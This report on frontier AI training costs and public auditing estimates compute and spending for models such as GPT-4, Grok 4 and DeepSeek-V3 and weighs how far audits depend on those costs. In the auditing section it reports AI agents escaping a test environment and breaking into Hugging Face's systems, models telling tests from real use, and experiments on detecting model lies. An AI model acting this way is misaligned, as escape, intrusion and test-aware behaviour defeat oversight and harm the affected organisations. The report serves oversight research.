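# What frontier AI models cost to train, and whether public agencies can audit them

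## Training costs, audits and the supposed link between them

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make them, and developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Several governments now have bodies whose job is to check these models: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI); a testing body in the US Commerce Department (the US center), which has changed its name twice since 2023; and the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Their budgets are in the tens of millions of dollars a year or less. This gap does not by itself show that a public agency cannot audit a model it could not afford to build.

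That conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the difference in budgets alone. It depends on what an audit consists of and how much of it requires computing on the scale of training.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter, and the largest models have billions or trillions of these. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into stages.

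Developers first collect and clean a large body of text, images and other material. In pretraining, the model typically predicts the next word in this material repeatedly, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but little polish. In post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct. They then connect it to filters, search tools and a chat interface, and release it. Most frontier developers sell access over the internet and keep the weights to themselves. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. It has become a larger expense with recent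 "reasoning" models, which write out long intermediate steps before they reply.

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model, where each operation is one piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Bengio and colleagues say the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many. A hundred thousand such chips would take just under twelve days if they ran perfectly, and longer in practice because they never do.

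More training compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which over the past decade has improved performance on many tasks at once. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Costs have grown more slowly, at about 3.5 times a year since 2020, presumably because each operation has become cheaper. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, by a factor of two to six according to one estimate in the same report. So far they have used such savings to build better models rather than to spend less. The final training run, which produces the released model, is only part of the computing. Developers also use compute on earlier experiments and failed runs, and all of this development work is covered by the term research compute.

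### Four ways to check a model

A public body that wants to know whether a model is safe, or whether its developer has told the truth about it, could use any of four methods, whose requirements differ a good deal. It could try to repeat the training. It could evaluate the finished model by testing what it can do and how it behaves. It could study the model's parameters and internal activity. Or it could check the developer's records and claims against evidence such as logs, internal test results and interviews with staff.

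| Kind of check | Computing | Staff | Access | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the training | At least as much as the final training run | Engineers who can run very large chip clusters | Training data, code and settings | Power to demand trade secrets, unless the developer shares them |
| Evaluate the finished model | Inference, more of it for longer tasks | Test designers and subject experts, for example in biology or hacking | Queries and answers, preferably before release and with safety filters off | None for a model on sale; consent or compulsion for an unreleased one |
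| Inspect the internals | Inference, plus some further training and analysis | Researchers who specialise in how networks work inside | Weights and internal activity, in a secure setting | Consent or compulsion, with strict duties of confidentiality |
| Check records and claims | Usually little | Auditors, lawyers, security specialists and people who can read training logs | Documents, logs, employees, premises | Power to demand documents and interviews, and to penalise false statements |

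Of the ways to audit a model, only repeating the training run needs computing on the scale of training, and it also needs the developer's data and methods, which an agency cannot simply buy. Developers seldom disclose their training data in any detail, and even an auditor with full access to a model's internals typically does not get it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. Without the data and methods, an agency that spent a billion dollars on training would end up with a different model from the one it meant to check.

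Testers evaluate a model by setting it tasks and scoring the results. This uses inference, and the cost depends on the number of tasks and the token budget, which is the amount of text the model may read and write on each task. Testers usually have black-box access, which means they see only the model's answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish this from grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access, which gives testers full access to the model and lets them train it further. They treat testing time as a separate matter, and it is often short. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

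*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for access to code, documentation, data and the findings of internal tests. These records help auditors decide where to look. They also matter because some claims can't be tested by questioning the model, such as a claim that its developer guards the weights properly.

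An audit here means an independent check of a developer's models, practices and claims against evidence, some of it not public. It can combine evaluating models, inspecting their internals and checking records. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit. The lightest takes a few weeks and uses black-box access and a limited set of documents, while the heaviest is continuous and strict enough to verify a treaty between states that distrust each other. The auditor does not retrain the model at any level; the closest equivalent is a tamper-evident account of how the company has used its chips. Brundage and colleagues guess, very roughly, that the lightest audit would cost $300,000 and the heaviest several million dollars a year, but they consider the two upper levels out of reach for now, for technical and organisational reasons.

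*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether an agency short of one resource can make do with more of another. The researchers trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each auditor's access to the target model, number of queries and size. One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. With a reasonably large auditor, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Another task was to catch a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to a different one. Auditors given only the model's final answers did no better than chance on this task, regardless of their size or number of queries.

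Lie detection in four open-weight language models gave a more mixed result. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internals averaged 0.90, while those with only 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer averaged 0.92. On kinds of lie they had not trained on, even auditors with full access and all the data fell to 0.67. These experiments were small. "Compute" in them means the size of a tiny detector, and the largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the cost of testing a frontier model. The result on manipulation should still apply to frontier models, because collecting more answers does not help when the answers contain no trace of tampering.

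### The replication argument

The case that high training costs weaken oversight has four steps.

1. Training a frontier model is very expensive, and the price is rising.
2. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the training.
3. They therefore depend on the developer for the models and for the facts about them.
4. Oversight is therefore weak, because the companies under scrutiny control the evidence.

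As early as 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued that the gap in computing between industry and universities limited outsiders' ability to scrutinise developers' technical claims, and proposed public support so that others could attempt replications. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, measured the gap in a set of 650 notable models. Academic laboratories' share of large-scale models (the top quarter by compute for their time) fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% by the early 2020s. The paper warned that this would lead to less outside scrutiny.

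The best-known recent statement of the link is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing and talent, and expect the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend holds. They write that these sums make independent replication "cost-prohibitive" and so limit researchers' ability to scrutinise specific technical decisions. They add that the leading companies have more capable systems in-house than any they offer to the public, which further widens the gap between the companies and outside researchers.

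The passage makes a narrower claim than the four steps, because it concerns only independent researchers and the study of training methods. It does not say that an agency needs a training cluster to test a model. The same chapter also discusses secrecy as a separate problem. It says developers withhold information about their training data to protect their intellectual property and competitive position, and that this sometimes hides questionable practices, such as the use of unlicensed material. The first two steps therefore have good support, at least for the newest models. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate quoted above, matching today's performance in two years will take between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the compute, so an agency could in principle study models that were no longer competitive. The third step is more doubtful. Outsiders do depend on developers, but it is not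 clear that the price of training is the reason.

### The crash-test objection

Testing a product does not require making it. A crash-test laboratory needs cars, a barrier, instruments and people who can read them, but not an assembly line. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, an independent testing organisation whose mark appears on 22 billion products a year. AISI and the US center did not have to train a frontier model to test models before release. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies found safety problems in these tests, which the developers then fixed.

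Besiroglu and colleagues give another example, though it runs somewhat against their own argument. Google released a language model called BERT in 2018, and the number of papers studying it and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Training such a model from scratch could already be too expensive for a university project, but researchers were able to study it because they could download it.

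The comparison with cars is imperfect. A laboratory can buy a car from a dealer without telling the manufacturer, but only the developer can supply a model before its release, and a model kept inside the company never goes on sale. Cars also behave much the same on the test track as on the road. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. These are serious problems for AI testing, but a larger training budget would not remove them.

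In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The inquiry that followed fell far short because the investigators lacked authority, a problem unrelated to training costs that more chips would not have solved. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

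*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a capacity gap, which more resources can close, from a "control gap", where evaluators take part in the work but have no say over its priorities, methods or publication. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) similarly criticizes current practice for relying on the goodwill of a few companies. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, but under such a promise the developer still sets the terms. The replication argument treats the problem as a capacity gap, though it may be mostly a control gap.

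Some audit questions do require training a model. Research suggests that filtering dangerous material out of the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, but to measure how much a given filter achieves, someone has to train one model with it and one without. Smaller models may be enough for this, though it is uncertain how well their results carry over to frontier models. High training costs may also hinder audits indirectly. A company that has spent half a billion dollars on a training run has a strong reason to guard the resulting model, and an industry that spends on this scale can outbid governments for the few people who understand such systems. Both effects could occur even if nobody wanted to repeat a training run, but it is unclear how large they are.

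## Pricing GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from the outside

Developers seldom say what a training run cost, so nearly all available figures are outsiders' estimates. In April 2024, the *AI Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), estimated the computing cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at $191 million. Two months later, a more detailed study by some of the same researchers, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024), put the same two runs at $40 million and $30 million. Most of the gap comes from differences in what each estimate counts as a cost.

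The study draws on a database kept by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. From 796 notable models, the researchers picked 41, released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. They also collected 142 historical prices for buying or renting AI chips. They first estimated how long the chips ran, often from the amount of computation the training took, and then estimated what that time cost.

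### How much computing the training took

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, sets out two main ways to estimate training compute. One is to count the operations:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes. For each token, every parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

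The other way starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and large training runs typically reach 30–50%. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, because utilisation is often a guess.

For GPT-4, the inputs to both formulas come from a leak. In July 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis sold its subscribers a report on the model. Its authors, Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, attributed their information only to "many sources". By the next day the details were on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A copy of the passage on training survives in Metaverse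 Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*. It gives about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, running for 90 to 100 days at 32–36% of peak speed. With 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and a utilisation of one third, the calculation is:

25,000 × (312 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × ⅓ × 8.2 million seconds ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Input | Value | Origin | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 A100s | The leaked report | Unconfirmed by OpenAI |
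| Peak speed | 312 trillion FLOP per second | The chip's specifications | Firm, if OpenAI used 16-bit arithmetic |
| Utilisation | 32–36% | The leaked report | Unconfirmed, but within the usual range |
| Time | 90–100 days | The leaked report | Unconfirmed by OpenAI |

The low ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the high ends 2.4 × 10²⁵, so the estimate is quite good if the leak is right. It is harder to say whether the leak is right. George Hotz, a well-known programmer, gave the same number of chips and about 90 days in *A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), but that post appeared four weeks after the leak and may simply repeat it. Its total of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would also require a utilisation of nearly one half.

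Counting operations provides a rough check. According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 blocks called experts, with about 111 billion parameters each, and each token passes through only two experts. The formula should therefore use only the parameters that are active for each token. Two experts and 13 trillion training tokens give 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the parts of the network that every token passes through would add to that. Using all 1.8 trillion parameters would give 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly seven times too much.

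The agreement between 1.7 and 2.1 suggests that the arithmetic is right and shows that the leaked numbers are consistent with each other. It is weak evidence that they are true, since they all come from one report. Some weeks earlier, Hotz had spread a rumour that GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. That gives almost the same total number of parameters, but the operation count would double if each token still used two experts.

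In its documentation, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" record, a label that allows for an error of about thirtyfold in either direction. The label reflects the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and data), so the compute estimate may be more accurate than the label suggests. In a separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI rates the same estimate "low-precision", a milder warning.

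Gemini Ultra's training compute is even harder to estimate. The same list puts it at 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice GPT-4's, based on what is known of Google's hardware and on the model's test scores. To infer compute from scores, researchers take models whose training compute is known, fit a curve of score against compute for each test, and read off the compute that matches the new model's score. When they tried this on models whose compute they already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0.

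### What the chips cost while they worked

A developer that buys chips still owns them when the training ends. The amortised method therefore charges the run only for the value that the hardware loses in the meantime, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assume that this value falls as better chips reach the market, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after one year. For runs much shorter than a year, this comes to:

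Hardware cost ≈ value of one chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate of loss (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10).

We can apply the formula to GPT-4 using the study's own constants. An A100 sold for about $15,000 in 2020. The rest of the server multiplies that by 1.66, and the network between servers by another 1.23, bringing the total to about $30,600 a chip. At that price, all 25,000 chips would have cost about $770 million, close to the study's estimate of $800 million. OpenAI finished training in August 2022, so the chips were about 21 months old when the run began and had kept about 57% of their value, or $17,400 each. The run used 57 million chip-hours, or about 6,500 chip-years. Multiplying 6,500 by 0.32 and by $17,400 gives roughly $37 million.

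Electricity makes up the rest. To estimate it, the researchers multiply the chip-hours by the hardware's rated power, the share of that power it draws in practice (75% for chips like the A100), an allowance for cooling and the industrial price of electricity. Electricity averages 9% of the combined cost across the models in the study. Adding it brings the estimate for GPT-4 to $40 million.

The cloud-price method is much simpler. It multiplies chip-hours by a published hourly rent. If the chip-hours are unknown, Epoch AI calculates them with the hardware formula, dividing the training compute by what one chip achieves in an hour. Stanford HAI's $78 million estimate for GPT-4 implies about $1.37 per chip-hour, and the amortised figure implies about $0.70. The leaked report assumed $1 and gave a cost of $63 million, slightly more than the $60 million its own inputs produce (25,000 chips running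 for 100 days, or 60 million chip-hours).

Across the whole sample, cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as those from the amortised method. Cottier and colleagues attribute this to large developers owning their chips or renting them under private agreements, rather than paying the public price. The researchers had already used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, because the quotes they requested from providers were often well below list price. Cloud prices also have to cover the building, its staff, repairs, interest, idle hours and the provider's profit. The amortised method leaves out most of these, so part of the difference is real costs that it misses.

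Gemini Ultra's cloud price is more than six times its amortised cost. Google trained the model on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but does not sell, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one was worth. For the version released in 2021, they took the geometric mean of the estimated manufacturing cost, about $2,200, and the estimated price of an equivalent chip on the open market, about $12,100. This gave about $5,200. Renters pay a market rate for the same chip, and the difference is large enough that GPT-4 cost more by the amortised method, while Gemini Ultra cost well over twice as much as GPT-4 at cloud prices.

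In any case, the estimates are too uncertain to give much confidence in that order. The study's 90% range for the amortised cost is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models that used chips such as Nvidia's, and 0.2 to 5 times for models that used TPUs. That gives a range of $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4 and $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra.

The researchers could compare their estimates with reported costs in only two cases, and the amortised estimate was too low in both. Meta's OPT-175B cost about $2 million according to its developers' logbook, against an amortised estimate of $700,000 and a cloud-price estimate of $1.5 million. The final training run of BLOOM, an open model from an international research project, cost about $1.2 million, judging by its share of the budget. The amortised method gave less than $1 million and the cloud-price method $2 million. These models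 are a poor guide to GPT-4, which used about fifty times the compute of OPT-175B and whose developer had much more bargaining power.

*Report on Frontier Model Training* gives a much larger figure for GPT-4, about half a billion dollars, because it counts everything a company must spend to be able to create the model, including the full purchase of the hardware. It compares long-term rental contracts to mortgages because they run for most of a chip's useful life. This is a sensible way to measure the barrier to founding a rival company, but it overstates the cost of the training itself, since the owner can reuse the chips for the next model.

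An agency that wanted to repeat a training run would probably own no cluster and get no special discount, so the cloud price is the best guide to its bill. For GPT-4 in 2022, that price was closer to $80 million than $40 million. The cost of that run has since fallen. By mid-2023, according to the leaked report, about 8,200 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could have completed it in 55 days, which comes to $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta had the capacity for 23 such runs a month.

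### Adding staff and experiments

For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues also used a third method, which covers all of development, including staff pay.

The researchers multiplied the compute of the final run by a factor to cover experiments, failed attempts, later adjustments and testing. The evidence for this factor is thin and rather mixed. Training smaller versions of GPT-3 added at least 14% to the compute of its final run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run, and about 63% of BLOOM's compute went on models other than the biggest one. The researchers settled on a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, this raises the hardware cost to about $90 million. Companies' accounts show that they now spend far more on computing beyond their final runs.

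To estimate pay, the researchers started from the published lists of contributors, 284 people for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini Ultra. They guessed what fraction of each person's time went into the model, usually about 20%, and used a median cost of $330,000 per person per year, including shares in the company. All three inputs are uncertain, and a long list of contributors can inflate the result. The researchers think this happened with Gemini Ultra, even though they assumed 428 of its contributors gave only about 1% of their time.

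Across the four models, hardware makes up 47–64% of the total cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Excluding equity, the staff portion drops to 19–33%. In the estimates for final runs, which leave out staff, chips average 44% of the cost, other server parts 29% and the network between servers 17%. If GPT-4's hardware share lies within the range for the four models, the whole project cost between $140 million and $190 million.

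A large part of that money paid for specialists. A public agency would also need such specialists if it wanted to train models, or even to follow closely how someone else had trained one. Cheaper chips would not reduce this cost.

### Two growth rates and a forecast

Cottier and colleagues fitted a trend line to the 41 models and found that the amortised cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Cloud prices give a similar factor of 2.5 a year (2.1 to 3.1), so the choice of method affects the trend much less than it affects the estimate for any single model. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), an early summary of the study, also reports a factor of 2.4, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1, from a sample of 45 models.

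The faster rate that Bengio and colleagues quote, 3.5 times a year since 2020, also appears in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The two rates cover different periods and different sets of models. The slower one, 2.4 times a year, begins in 2016 and includes systems that played games or recognised images. Some of those were expensive for their time. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero cost $600,000 in 2017, while OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost $4,000 in 2019. High early costs flatten a trend line. Excluding models that used TPUs also raises the slower rate to 3.0 (2.4 to 3.7).

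The dashboard gives no confidence interval for the 3.5, but its components imply a rough one. If compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 40–50% more computing than the year before, spending must grow by a factor of about 3.3 to 3.6. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 for the growth in compute, which would put the growth in cost between about 2.7 and 4.3. That range barely overlaps with the interval around 2.4. Policy writers sometimes combine the two estimates. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper on national AI strategies, write that the cost of the leading edge grows by "two to three and a half" times a year. This is a fair account of the spread, but it is not a confidence interval.

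The well-known forecast of billion-dollar training runs uses the slower rate. Cottier and colleagues started with GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023, assumed growth of 2.4 times a year, and reached about $1 billion at the start of 2027. The forecast assumes that the trend continues without a break, and it applies only to models that a developer announces. It also starts from the most expensive model of its day, which cost more than the trend line would have predicted. The ends of the confidence interval for growth would give about $560 million and $2.3 billion, and that range doesn't include the error in GPT-4's cost.

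The researchers thought that training costs might cross the threshold sooner. They cited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to a billion dollars that year. No published estimate for a 2024 model comes near that sum.

### The record for 2025 and 2026

The table compares Epoch AI's amortised estimates with cloud-price figures. The cloud-price figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the 2025 AI Index, as reproduced in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, and include a small adjustment for inflation.

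| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Amortised cost | Cloud-price cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $79 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $170 million |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | $107 million |
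| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $490 million | $490 million |

In the two years and four months after GPT-4, the highest amortised estimate rose only from $40 million to $50 million. The estimate for the next record, Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI, was about ten times higher, at $490 million. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million H100-hours and prices them at $1.90 to $2.20 each. A second calculation, from depreciation and electricity, gives the same total. It differs slightly from the 2024 study's calculation because it estimates how long the chips will stay useful and charges the run for its share of that period. The comparison with GPT-4's $40 million is therefore not exact, but Grok 4 used 24 times as much compute and clearly cost more.

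Both methods start from the same estimate of chip-hours, which is the main source of uncertainty, so their close match is little evidence that the estimate is right. Epoch AI derived it from what was known about Grok 3, the previous model, and from assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. Epoch AI describes xAI's public statements as often vague.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, may have cost almost as much. Epoch AI assumes it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a total of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion. The true values are unlikely to be all low or all high, so the likely range is narrower, with a middle value near $400 million. Still, these inputs barely allow for a billion-dollar run in 2024, which would make Amodei's remark less far off than the table suggests.

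After that, the best models were no longer always the ones trained with the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5, its flagship model released in August 2025, than GPT-4.5. New post-training methods had made it possible to get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Anthropic itself put the cost of training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, at a few tens of millions of dollars.

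Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies instead used much of their computing for experiments, testing many training recipes before committing to a long run. It also notes that reviewers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller rivals. So for part of this period, the record training cost was a poor guide to what one of the best models cost to train. Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary and GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

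No public estimate shows whether it did. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of findings still named Grok 4 as the largest known training run, and at the beginning of December its cost table contained no models from 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* plots the highest estimate to date from the same database. In July 2026, that estimate was roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4.

These estimates leave the forecast unresolved, with less than a month to go. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from GPT-4, the most expensive run would have cost about $300 million by July 2025, and Grok 4 cost well above that. At the same growth rate from Grok 4, the most expensive run would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026, but the highest known estimate is half that.

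The lack of a higher number is weak evidence that no such run took place, because outsiders have had less and less information. For several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI could say only that training probably took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Test scores no longer help much in estimating training compute for models that reason at length before answering, since part of their performance comes from computing done after training. The definition of training compute has also become less clear. If a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the compute used to train the large model should count toward the smaller one's total.

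The hardware for a billion-dollar run exists. At $2 per H100-hour, $1 billion pays for 500 million hours. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s and could supply those hours in two weeks if it did nothing else.

Some outsiders now use prices to estimate the size of 2026 models. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* compares what Anthropic charges for its models with what they should cost to run, and guesses that Mythos 5, one of the company's largest, has 1.3 trillion active parameters. Estimating the training cost would also require guessing the number of training tokens and the amount of computing used in post-training.

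## What company accounts show about the full cost

The estimates for GPT-4 and Grok 4 each cover one training run, but people use "the cost of a model" to mean at least three sums. The smallest is the cost of the final training run. The second, research compute, also includes experiments, abandoned models and generating synthetic training data. The third, the company's whole computing bill, also includes running models for customers.

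Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Over the whole year, Anthropic spent around a hundred times as much on training models, $4.1 billion, according to reporting by The Information, a technology news site. That total doesn't include all of Sonnet's training cost, since much of the work on it probably took place in 2024. In a breakdown of several AI companies' expenses based on that reporting, Epoch AI adds an estimated $2.7 billion for inference, which brings Anthropic's computing bill for 2025 to $6.8 billion.

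The cost that matters for oversight depends on what an agency wants to do. With the developer's code, data and settings, it could repeat a model's training for roughly the price of the final run. If it had to find out for itself which methods work, it would also have to pay for much of the research.

### The $5.6 million model

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones. In its technical report, the company put the cost of training at $5.576 million. It based this figure on 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those GPU-hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

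These hours are believable. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To do that in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips had to run at about 35% of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, an ordinary rate. DeepSeek also did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and many news stories mistakenly gave $5.6 million as the cost of developing a rival to OpenAI's best models. DeepSeek had stated, in the same report that gave the figure, that it left out earlier research and experiments with the model's design, methods and data. The figure also left out staff and the purchase of the chips. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, partly because investors began to doubt that AI companies would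 need so many chips.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is the cost of a final training run, so it is fairer to compare it with another final run than with the billions that OpenAI spends in a year on research or on all its computing. GPT-4's final run would have cost about $79 million at cloud prices, or fourteen times as much. It used about six times the compute, and each operation cost roughly twice as much on the older chips. DeepSeek therefore did reduce the cost of training, but by much less than the headlines implied.

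### How much of the research compute goes into final runs

Developers rarely publish their spending on research compute. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both also publish most of their models, which lets outsiders estimate the cost of the final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used these figures to compare the two companies with OpenAI, for which Epoch AI had already made an estimate.

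Research for a model happens months before its release, so Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later. They took training compute figures for most of these models from Epoch AI's database and converted them to dollars with the cloud-price method.

Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15–35% for most training. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from rewards, because the model spends much of that time writing answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random. In each round they applied the same utilisation and price to every model, because they judged that both depend mostly on the market and the period.

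DeepSeek-V3 provides a rough test of this method because its developer published the chip-hours. At 25% utilisation, $2 per chip-hour and the peak speed that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit training, the method gives 2.4 million chip-hours and a cost of $4.8 million. The developer reported 2.8 million chip-hours and $5.6 million.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
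|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Each row has a weakness. For OpenAI, both the research total and the cost of the final runs are estimates, because the company had not published accounts. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That share is probably too low, because the research total still includes work on video. Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses also gives MiniMax $142 million of research compute for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than the table gives for those months plus the previous quarter, so at least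 one of the two periods is presumably wrong. Z.ai's total covers only the fees it paid to outside providers, so counting its own hardware would make the share smaller.

The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers look for faults, than during a final run, when engineers keep them busy. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

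Even so, the main finding, that final runs took less than half of research compute, is fairly safe for these three companies. Final runs would reach half only if their estimated cost were too low by a factor of two for MiniMax, four for Z.ai and five for OpenAI. The exact percentages are much less reliable, and three companies are too few to support a general claim about the industry, let alone about the largest developers in 2026.

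Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments than the leaders. These companies can read published research, copy what has worked elsewhere or train on a rival model's answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for that last purpose. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

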